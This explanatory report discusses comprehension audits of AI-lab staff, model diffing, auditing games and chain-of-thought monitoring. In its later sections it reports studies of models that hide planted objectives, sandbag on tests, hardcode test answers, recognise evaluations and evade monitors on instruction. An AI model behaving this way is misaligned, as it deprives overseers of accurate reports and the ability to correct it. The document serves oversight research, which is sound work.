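Each comprehension audit covers one contribution, meaning a unit of research work that somebody is accountable for and that changes the laboratory's products or beliefs. It might be a new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or a finished experiment and its conclusion. A contribution can be any size, and may include many pull requests or the work of hundreds of agents running at once. Unlike a coverage rule, this definition gives a laboratory no advantage for splitting its work into smaller changes, and it counts an experiment even if adopting the result alters only one setting in the code.

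Whoever directed the work and accepted its results must answer for all of it, however much of it AI agents did. How much they must know depends on the topic. Bodkin and colleagues set three tiers of required knowledge. The table applies these tiers to Birch, the invented laboratory that trained its model with a reward formula nobody could explain.

| Tier | Topics | A question for Birch's staff |
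|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, what the software does, how the team reached its decisions | What does each extra term in the formula reward, and why did you add it? |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results | How much did the small test model improve, and did any score fall? |
| Limited | The model's inner workings, root causes of its behaviour | None that goes beyond what the industry knows, such as why the model also improved at chemistry |

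Birch's staff would fail on the question about the extra terms.

### How an audit works

The process has six stages. In the first, onboarding, the auditors learn the company's methods much as a new engineer would. They need the company's source code and internal documents, and they need to be as expert as the people they will question. They then monitor the research, following planned training runs, releases, incidents, the allocation of computing power, and figures such as comment rates. Next they select which contributions to examine, within a fixed budget of audits. They may choose a contribution because it is important or new, or because its review figures look bad, but they should also choose some at random to follow trends.

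In the fourth stage, the audit itself, the auditors first read the code, experimental results and records of decisions without telling the team. If they see good evidence that people understood the work, or think the risk is low, they can stop there and write a short screening report, unless they drew the contribution at random. Otherwise they call a meeting, and the team learns of the audit only then. The meeting has to happen soon enough that no one can catch up on work they never understood, though Bodkin and colleagues don't fix a number of days. If the team misses the deadline, its work goes on hold, as if it had failed, until the meeting takes place.

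The company proposes who will attend, and the auditors check the names against the history of the work. They can call in anyone who played a material part and disregard anyone who played none. The meeting resembles an oral thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say when an answer depends on something they learned after the work was finished, because the auditors grade what contributors knew at the time.

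The three grades are pass, conditional pass and fail. To pass, at least one person must answer adequately on every topic the auditors raise. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for improvement and applies to gaps in less critical areas or to knowledge lost when an expert left. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues would give the remaining staff about two months to relearn what that expert knew. A single critical gap results in a fail, as does a pattern of weak answers about an important part of the work.

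The fifth stage is the company's response to a failure. The team stops developing the contribution. The company may not release any system that depends on it, or use one internally, even for testing, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. An executive becomes responsible for the repair. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. In the last stage, the auditors and the board look for trends, revise the grading rules and publish reports.

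A single failure stops one piece of work and whatever depends on it, and the rest of the laboratory carries on. Birch could not release or use its new model until somebody could explain the reward formula.

### The question that exposed the gap

The five-person team in the fictional case had built software that picked the best of many versions of a model for other teams to use. The team leader came to the meeting with the two people who had contributed most.

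An auditor asked the team leader to describe the software from start to finish, and he did so well. The software gave each version a single score that combined its accuracy, the share of older tests it still passed, and a safety rating. The auditor asked why the team hadn't set a separate minimum for each of the three, and the leader said that separate minimums had held up too many runs. The auditor then asked what happened to a run that stopped early. The leader said the software would exclude it from the ranking.

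The auditor asked to see where. One of the contributors opened the code and found the rule that filled in missing scores with the median. Suppose a run scores 90 for accuracy but crashes before the other two tests, and the median score among completed runs is 80 on each of those tests. The software gives the crashed run 80 on both, for an average of 83. If the best completed run averaged 82, the crashed run wins, and other teams receive a model that has never had a safety test. The auditor asked whether this had ever happened, and the leader didn't know.

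The team passes on design but fails on what its software does. That is enough to fail the whole contribution, because this part of the software selects the models other teams receive. Before the software can send out any more models, the team has to find out whether an unfinished run ever won, correct the scoring, and show the auditors that it now understands how the scoring works.

The leader's wrong answer was a sensible assumption, and an auditor with a fixed list of questions would probably have accepted it, so Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to be free to ask follow-up questions. The contributor found the real behaviour just by looking, so the team could have found it too but had not paid attention.

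An AI model, Claude Fable, generated the case and Bodkin and colleagues edited it, so it is not evidence that audits work. A real examiner might never think to ask about unfinished runs. Bodkin and colleagues also describe every process measure as healthy, which isn't quite right, because the team's output and comment rate had already drawn the auditors' attention. A team whose figures hadn't moved would have faced an audit only if the auditors chose it for another reason or at random.

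Bodkin and colleagues give a second invented case in which the team passes. An engineer ran a set of tests twice because one reasoning score swung by six points the first time. The engineer could name three possible causes but didn't know which was right, reported the second run, and admitted having no good reason for discarding the first. Bodkin and colleagues treat this as poor scientific judgement by someone who understands the work, so the team gets recommendations instead of a failing grade. They want to avoid giving people a reason to hide problems. But under this approach a laboratory could pass every audit while making bad decisions that it could explain.

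### How many audits it takes

Auditors can examine only a small part of a laboratory's work. Suppose that a share *f* of all its contributions would fail an audit. A contribution drawn at random then passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent draws all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The auditors want the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, to be *p* or higher, so (1 − *f*)ⁿ must be no more than 1 − *p*. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *f*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

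*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*),

rounded up to a whole number.

If a quarter of the contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one that does, the formula gives 4.605 / 0.2877, or just over 16, so they need 17 audits. For a 10% failure rate and a 90% chance, it gives 21.9, so they need 22. Bodkin and colleagues publish the same two numbers.

Their calculation assumes that an audit never misses a real failure. In the fictional case, an auditor who accepted the leader's answer about unfinished runs would have passed the team. If auditors miss half of the real failures, a laboratory where 10% of the work should fail will appear to have a failure rate of 5%. The 22 audits then have only a 68% chance of finding at least one failure, and auditors would need 45 audits to raise that chance back to 90%.

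| Share of work that nobody adequately understands | Audits for a 90% chance, if auditors catch every failure | Audits for a 90% chance, if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 18 |
| 10% | 22 | 45 |
| 5% | 45 | 91 |
| 1% | 230 | 460 |

Nobody knows which row describes a leading laboratory. Surveys of ordinary software teams suggest poor understanding is common. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports that 81% of teams told TestMu AI, a software-testing company, that they had merged AI-generated code they did not fully understand. According to Inc. Russia, only 26% of 377 engineers and team leaders surveyed by LeadDev were confident they understood AI-written code as well as code written by people, although 82% said their staff still checked most or all of it by hand. These figures don't show what share of contributions would fail, because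 they count teams and people who admit to a problem, and a team that has merged such code once may understand nearly everything else it merges.

Random draws are good at finding a widespread loss of understanding, which is what Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits to detect, but they can easily miss a single dangerous gap. If the auditors drew 22 of Birch's 100 weekly changes at random, they would have a 22% chance of including the reward formula. An auditor who chose by importance would probably pick it first. The auditors' judgement therefore matters most in a laboratory whose staff understand nearly all of its work.

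A government might prefer to set the line at a failure rate, say 10%, but it could learn very little about that rate from 22 audits. If two of them ended in failure, the observed rate would be 9%, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 29%, so the laboratory's true rate could be far below the limit or far above it.

### Time and cost

Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial at one leading laboratory, with no binding consequences. Two outside auditors would spend two weeks on onboarding and then 11 weeks carrying out 22 audits together. The trial would last about three months and take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time. If four members of staff attended each 90-minute meeting, they would spend 132 hours in meetings, or about 150 hours including time spent reading reports. Each audit would therefore take about 45 hours of the auditors' time and 7 hours of the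 laboratory's, not counting what the company spends on onboarding the auditors and giving them access.

This is a small expense for a company that spends billions on chips. The larger burden is understanding the changes well enough to explain them. Alder, the other invented laboratory, accepted only 300 of a possible 2,000 changes a week because its staff couldn't explain more than that. Examining Alder's researchers would take a few hours a week, but being ready for the examination means giving up 1,700 changes a week.

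Three months is a long time at a leading laboratory, though. Companies usually release a model with a system card, a document about its abilities and safety tests. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July 2026, and Bodkin and colleagues date the one for GPT-6 Astra to 3 September, eight weeks later. A three-month trial that began with the July release would have ended about five weeks after the September one. In eight weeks, including onboarding, two auditors could finish 12 audits, which gives a 72% chance of finding a failure if the true rate is 10%. A second pair would make 22 audits possible in that time, but if auditors missed half of the failures, they would need 45 audits, which would take one pair almost six months. The comparison is a little unfair, because companies start work on a model long before its release and permanent auditors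 would not need onboarding each time.

The trial would measure whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time, and whether they can prepare each audit within the time allowed. It could not show that the audits detect staff who don't understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody failed, the staff might understand their work well or the examination might be too easy, and the results wouldn't show which. One way to test the audits would be to send some people into the meeting to answer questions about work they had no part in, and see whether the auditors noticed.

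### Licensing the people who run reactors

Some people who run dangerous technology already have to take examinations. In the United States, nuclear power reactor operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC, reactor operators answer 75 written questions and senior operators 100. Both groups also take a simulator test and carry out set tasks while an examiner watches. The agency estimates that it holds 48 examinations a year and that each takes 714 hours. That is about 16 times the auditors' hours for one comprehension audit, although several applicants can sit the same examination.

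The main difference is how much people know about the subject. Physicists and engineers have long understood how a reactor behaves, so an examiner can write a question with one correct answer and a simulator can reproduce an accident. A comprehension auditor has to write new questions for each contribution, about a recipe that perhaps no other company has used, and may not know the right answers until the team gives them. Bodkin and colleagues make the same contrast between an operator's examination, which covers what the reactor will do, and an audit, which mostly covers what the staff did.

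The rules for examining reactor operators are also more developed than those for comprehension audits. *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan et al., 2021) sets out how the NRC prepares and grades its examinations. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021) lists 26 separate standards in that document, which is about 450 pages long and replaced a 605-page version. The rubric for comprehension audits has a short description of each grade for five topics, and no auditor has used it.

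Even a mature standard may not suit a new technology. The NRC wrote its standard for large light-water reactors, the common type of power reactor, and had to issue separate guidance for examining the operators of other designs. Federal rules also require the agency to use the criteria in effect six months before the examination date (FindLaw), which keeps the examination fair to people who have been studying for it. In AI research, a rubric fixed six months in advance could miss the methods behind several new models.

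At first, only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) own examiners or contractors prepared nuclear licensing examinations, but later the NRC let power companies prepare them. While designing this change, it identified weaknesses in independence, public confidence and examination security, and it restricted which staff could take part. An AI company that helped choose the questions or the people who answer them would create the same problems, and it would have more to lose from a failed examination than a power company does.

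### Cramming and blame

Researchers could cram for an examination, so Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions that a rehearsed answer won't cover, and records from when the team approved the work. The records are the weakest protection, because an AI agent can write a persuasive account of why a team made a decision, with the right date on it, whether or not anybody on the team read it. The ban on AI help may also be hard to enforce if people attend by video, since many participants in Shen and Tamkin's early trials broke a similar rule.

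A laboratory could also assign one person on each project to learn the whole contribution and pass every audit, while everyone else stopped reading the work. Auditors could summon other contributors, but the rules require only one of the people responsible to be able to answer. It is debatable whether this is cheating, since somebody would understand the work. The arrangement would protect people less if that person had no power to reject a change.

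Some preparation serves the audits' purpose, such as when researchers study their agents' work all year because an auditor could come at any time. Bodkin and colleagues expect some of this, citing a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and trusted automation less.

Engineers may also take the blame for a system they were never given time to understand. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the team is collectively responsible, that an executive is responsible for the repair, and that a failure must not affect anyone's performance review. They also tell auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and imperfect English. These rules would help with formal punishment, but they would do less about blame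 from colleagues who know whose answer delayed the release. The pressure on that person would be much worse if a failed audit could set off a dispute between governments.

### Auditors who depend on the company

Bodkin and colleagues admit that few organisations have the expertise for these audits, and that those few mostly rely on the companies for access. The auditors should therefore be outsiders whom the company didn't choose, working under a law that requires the audits. For access, they would build on *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which describes four levels of assurance. From the second level up, outside auditors work with a company for months and have authority to interview its staff.

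Companies have so far agreed to much less than this. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees who are not on the approved list approach Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that there are no settled standards for such work yet.

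A comprehension audit could hardly work on these terms. Its auditors have to be able to summon whoever approved the change, because a company that controlled the list of interviewees could send only its best explainers. Reporting would also be difficult, because what employees say is the main evidence in a comprehension audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

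Evaluators can also have financial ties to AI companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power, with no uniform rules for evaluators.

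Independent auditors can also fail to keep up with the work. The outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site in total. According to their report, quoted in Mother Jones, there was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI to prepare, but the auditors must understand the work well enough to question its makers. 45 hours may not be enough to do that for a contribution by hundreds of agents.

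### No trial so far

No trial of comprehension audits had become public by early December 2026. The assessments OpenAI has agreed to cover models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of the four is tasked with checking whether OpenAI's researchers understand what they approved.

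Companies' existing certificates don't cover this either. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it checks whether management processes exist, not what staff understand.

A trial would not add much to the work already under way. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, or about 4,000 hours if they work full time, which is four times what the audit trial would need. OpenAI would have to let auditors question people it had not approved in advance, and accept that some of those people might be unable to answer.

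## Explaining the changes in a new model and repeating the results

A comprehension audit depends on who attends the meeting, and a company may want to control that. Inspectors could test the work instead of the people. If a laboratory understands its new model, its staff should be able to explain what each change did, and someone other than the AI agents should be able to reproduce the results.

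### The edit and its effect

Explaining a change can mean explaining the edit or explaining what the edit did to the trained model. For example, the code of a filter for duplicated web pages shows which pages it deletes, but not why the model trained on the filtered text is better at mathematics or how else that model differs. To find that out, somebody has to study the model itself.

Comprehension audits require staff to explain the edit but not the model's inner workings. A stricter red line could require both. At Birch, the invented laboratory with the unexplained reward formula, staff would then have to say what the extra terms reward and find out whether the model had learned to reason carefully or only to look careful. They could know what the terms reward and still not know what the model had learned, because a model can learn something its developers never meant to reward.

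### Comparing a model before and after a change

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Hardly any of these numbers mean anything on their own, so interpretability researchers train a second program, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each list as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. They call these items features, and many match something a person can name, such as legal language or flattery.

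A crosscoder builds one dictionary for two models, so that researchers can see which features the models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare this to software review, in which a programmer reads what has changed in a new version and not the whole program. They suggest that such a comparison might have caught, before its release, a 2025 OpenAI update that made a model flatter its users. Anthropic has used the technique to follow how, during training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of being tested.

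For each feature, the crosscoder learns how strongly it contributes to each model's activations. If the strength is *a* in the new model and *b* in the old one, the relative strength is

*r* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A feature with a strength of 3 in both models has *r* = 0.5, so the change probably didn't affect it. A feature with a strength of 9 in the new model and 1 in the old one has *r* = 0.9 and may be new. Researchers then read the passages where the feature is most active, and turn it up or down to see how the model's answers change.

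Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss differences between models because their training favours features that help to describe both. To correct this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Without telling the program to look for politics, they compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Turning the Qwen feature up or down switched censorship of sensitive topics on or off.

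It is harder to measure how much the method misses. In an artificial test, 102 of 2,048 known concepts were present in only one of the two models. The new version found more of these 102 than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a worthwhile trade-off for safety work. Nobody has a list of the true differences between real models, so they had to rely on substitutes, such as an AI judge's rating of whether a feature had the same effect in both models.

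The size and kind of the change also matter. Extra training on a single topic is fairly easy to detect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after such training, and guessed the topic much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. Subtler changes are harder to detect, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover them. Methods for comparing models with different designs are at an early stage. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a model that uses only some of its parameters for each word with one that uses all of them, and concludes that the method still needs significant work.

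A more basic problem with explaining a training recipe this way is that a laboratory normally trains only one full-size model. To isolate the effect of the filter, it would need two that differ only in the filter. Comparing the new model with the previous generation would show the combined effect of hundreds of changes. If Birch's staff found a new feature that was active whenever the model seemed to be under assessment, they would have good reason to worry, but they wouldn't know whether the reward formula had caused it.

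### Looking for planted flaws

Nobody knows all the flaws in a real model, so researchers test their methods by planting one and asking other people to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early exercise by Marks and co-authors (2025), who gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded it, then trained it further to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model with auditing tools without knowing the objective, and three found it.

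That result is encouraging, but it comes from one model with one flaw. An exercise at the UK AI Security Institute went much worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability during tests. A second team had 160 hours of work to identify those two. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that hid ability and wrongly flagging all three that did not. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models itself, it judged two correctly. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average.

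The team that prepared the models was trying to deceive the auditors, so accidental flaws may be easier to find. Even so, the false accusations matter more for a red line than the missed flaw, because a government might act on a false suspicion about a rival's model, while a company that wrongly suspects its own model loses some time.

People can play this game only once with each model, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent and gave it many more models. They planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and used two methods of training the models not to admit to it, which makes 56 models. One behaviour is a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Another is leaving exploitable weaknesses in any reward function the model writes, which would matter a great deal to a laboratory whose AI agents design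 its rewards.

The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with a helper that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools for reading activations did less well overall, though they sometimes helped. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, but three other tools raised them to 14 or 15.

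The agent's success depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with plain conversation. A laboratory's score in such an exercise would therefore depend a good deal on who planted the flaws and how. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a deliberately planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops gradually during training.

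The agent often had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competition problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. People looking at the same output could make the same mistake, and a list of features is useful only if they can form the right hypothesis from it.

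These exercises are useful for measuring human understanding because somebody knows the correct answer. But they test whoever does the searching, which in AuditBench was an AI agent, so a laboratory could score well by buying good AI auditors. Chan and colleagues propose a related exercise called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and sees whether the company's usual safeguards catch it. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests the automated safeguards. The company could instead have only its research staff look for the sabotage, which would come closer to testing what they understand.

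### Reading a model's reasoning

People can learn something about a model without examining its activations, because current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If an agent writes that it will run a comparison five times and report the best score, anyone who reads the chain of thought will know how the agent got its result.

A model's written reasoning is useful only if it reflects what the model is computing and if whoever reads it notices the problems it reveals. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning, and from there to an outside monitor. Each link has its own limits, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. The monitor is increasingly another AI system, so readable reasoning can help catch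 a bad agent without adding to what any person knows.

In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues ask how long such aids will last. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations, reviewed the literature, and did their own analysis. They conclude that today's oversight depends on properties that AI systems happen to have now, and that many of these are likely to erode. They identify more than twenty ways this could happen.

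The chain of thought is the most informative of the aids examined, but it may be lost if developers adopt designs that reason in internal numbers instead of text. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. Models may also come to store their memories as numbers instead of text, or to keep learning after release, in which case the model in use would no longer be the one that auditors examined. Some models already recognise tests and change their behaviour, which makes the tests less informative.

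Methods that read activations could take over some of this work, and companies have started to use the simplest ones in their products. Taylor and colleagues consider the more advanced methods too immature for broad use where safety depends on them. Taylor, giving his own view on the forum LessWrong, thinks people can now usually catch an AI system that misbehaves deliberately, and can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of having it. A flaw that the model is unaware of is much harder to find.

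UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* is a set of expert judgements, and its ratings of how likely each change is apply only to the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. Its most useful observation for a red line is that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing. The institute recommends that developers measure and report these properties and keep the most informative and fragile ones, such as the chain of thought, out of training. A model that learns to produce reasoning its graders like may stop producing accurate reasoning.

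OpenAI published evidence of such a loss in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's chain of thought, compared with earlier models. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, warned of "unchecked alien intelligence". Gizmodo notes that he co-authored a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

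OpenAI qualified the finding in its safety overview of Astra. Most of the evidence came from tests in which the company had told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI had seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text, and in the company's tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These measurements, all OpenAI's own, are evidence that Astra can evade monitors when told to, but the company has published little to suggest that Astra does so unprompted.

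Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. The safety experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

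Less readable reasoning is weak evidence that a laboratory's staff have stopped understanding their own work. OpenAI's engineers may know exactly how a looped design works and have chosen it for its efficiency. But less readable reasoning does make it harder for staff to keep understanding their work, because it gives them less information about why an agent made a particular change.

### A fair baseline

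Since nobody fully understands the inner workings of human-built models either, supporters of a red line need a baseline that those models can meet.

Auditors could test whether people understand a new model less well than its predecessor by planting 20 similar flaws in a copy of each, then searching both with the same tools for the same amount of time. Finding 12 flaws in the older model and 6 in the new one would give them some reason for concern. But if the two models were equally easy to audit, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

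Auditors would also have to find out why any real decline happened. The new model might be harder to audit because AI agents designed its training, because engineers chose a looped design, or only because it is larger. A line on human understanding is meant for the first case. Taylor and colleagues expect more capable models to become harder to oversee in several ways no matter who builds them, so scores could also fall at a laboratory that uses no AI agents.

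Comparing each model with its predecessor would also shift the baseline every generation. If auditors found 12 flaws in one model, 11 in the next and 10 in the one after that, no single drop would look alarming, but after seven generations they would be finding 5. Governments could avoid this by comparing every new model with the same early one, but they would then need auditing tools that remained comparable for years, and better tools could hide a decline in what people know.

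A baseline that covers only the recipe, as in a comprehension audit, is easier to meet, but it leaves out the flaws that worry people most, such as a model behaving well because it recognises a test. Explaining effects probably works better as an extra check on the most important changes, such as a new reward formula, than as a condition for the whole model.

### Three ways to repeat a result

Researchers can repeat a result, such as the filter's claimed improvement to a model's mathematics, without looking inside the model. Scientists in every field repeat results, but "repeating a result" covers several activities that show very different things about understanding.

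| Way of repeating the result | What a match shows | What somebody has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code on the same data | The reported score came from this code | How to start the program |
| Rebuild the experiment from a written description, without AI | The description is complete and the result doesn't depend on a quirk in the original code | What each part is for and how to make it |
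| Test the claim by another method | The claim holds beyond the original experiment | What else would be true if the claim were right |

Rerunning the code would expose an agent that had invented its scores. It would also help expose one that had reported the best of five runs, because a useless filter would often fail to show a gain on the next run. But if some of the test questions were in the training text, the rerun would reproduce that mistake. An AI agent can also do the rerunning. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) says that AI agents reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago.

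Rebuilding the experiment from a description is more demanding. An engineer who had never seen the agent's code would read a page about the filter, write her own version and train her own pair of small models. If she got no improvement, the description might have left something out. Perhaps the agent's code also deleted very short pages, and that was what helped, though nobody had known it. If she did get the improvement, that would show that she understood the filter, although the people who approved it might still not understand it.

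The ban on using AI is necessary because an agent could turn the description into code without anyone understanding it. The ban would also make the exercise slow. If an agent wrote the filter in an hour and an engineer needs three days to rebuild it, a laboratory with 300 changes a week would need about 180 engineers working on this full-time, five days a week. Auditors could only ask for a sample, as with comprehension audits, and would have to watch the engineers work.

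Confirming the claim by another method requires working out what it implies. If duplicated pages make the model worse at mathematics, then adding duplicates to clean text should lower the score, and adding twice as many should lower it further. The test can also use new mathematics questions that nobody has put online. If it succeeds, the conclusion is much safer. Although this doesn't prove that the laboratory's staff understand the filter's code, whoever designed the test must have understood the question.

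### Why companies rarely repeat a full training run

All three methods are practical for small experiments but much less so for the full-size training run. If that run takes 50,000 chips for 60 days, repeating it would take another 3 million chip-days and produce a model much like the one the company already has. The two models wouldn't be identical, since training involves some randomness, and the company's researchers would have to decide how much difference to accept.

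Finding out what each change contributed would take far more computing. A laboratory that made 300 changes would have to train 300 more models, each without one of the changes. With the same chips, this would take about 49 years. Companies therefore test changes on small models and hope that the effects carry over. Much of what anyone understands about a leading model comes from experiments on smaller models, and this was true before AI agents did any of the work.

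Records can partly make up for this, because good logs let investigators repeat one episode of a model's behaviour without repeating the training that led to it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. Taylor lists reproducibility among the neglected areas of oversight.

### Shadow evaluations

Repeating a result can also mean giving the same question to a new researcher who hasn't seen the answer. Kirgis and colleagues did this with AI agents, in what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main research question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors graded its work.

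One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate credits for running experiments. The authors scored the agents' papers from 1 to 6. One got a 2, a rejection, and the other a 1, a strong rejection.

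The engineering had gone very well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They also wrote a script that regenerated every result, so their work would have passed a rerun. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the main agent caught a false or distorted result from one of its helpers five times.

The agents misjudged what their experiments had shown. They started with ideas similar to the authors', but tested them on small or hand-picked data and quickly gave up on them. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work, which the author who graded it called "a huge leap". AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the authors, and the agents responded by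 adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the AI reviewers could recognise good work, because the reviewers judged only bad papers.

The authors could see what was wrong because they had spent months on the same question. This suggests that a laboratory whose staff only approved finished work would lose the ability to spot such problems along with its understanding. Although its results would be easy to rerun, nobody could check its AI reviews. A government could use a shadow evaluation as an indicator by asking whether the laboratory still had people able to grade one.

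The evidence is limited because there were only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them doubted from the start that AI would soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected the design. They reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar failures, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models. They also don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open questions like these. Chen and colleagues' agents, described earlier, did well when they had a score to improve. Using the method as an indicator would also take a lot of experts' time and require research questions whose answers haven't been published.

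### A prediction test

In a cheaper test, staff would predict results before anyone has them. For example, auditors might choose 12 changes from the recipe for a new model. The researchers responsible for each change would predict, without AI help, whether removing it would raise or lower the model's score on a set of tests. The laboratory would then train a small model with all 12 changes and 12 more small models, each missing a different change.

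A researcher who guesses on all 12 changes has an even chance on each, so the 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely. One pattern has all 12 right, 12 have 11 right, and 66 have 10 right, so a guesser gets 10 or more right 1.9% of the time (79/4,096). Another 220 patterns have 9 right, so the chance of 9 or more is 7.3%. A pass mark of 10 would therefore exclude nearly all guessers.

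It would also exclude many people who know their work. A researcher who is right about each change 80% of the time would get 10 or more right only 56% of the time. A longer test is fairer. With 40 changes and a pass mark of 27, a guesser would still pass only 1.9% of the time, but that researcher would pass about 98% of the time.

The laboratory has enough chips for this test. A small model's score varies a little from run to run, so the laboratory should train each version three times. Testing 12 changes takes 13 versions, or 39 runs. If each run uses 200 chips for two days, the test takes 15,600 chip-days, about 0.5% of the 3 million chip-days for the full-size run in the earlier example. Testing 40 changes would take 123 runs, or about 1.6% of the full-size run's chip-days.

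A laboratory adopts changes because they seemed to help, so removing them will usually lower the score. If 10 of the 12 really help, somebody who answers "lower" every time will pass without knowing anything. Auditors should therefore also choose changes that made no lasting difference or did harm, and should not reveal the proportions. A guesser who knew that the test contained six of each kind, and gave six of each answer, would have a 4% chance of getting 10 or more right, up from 1.9%.

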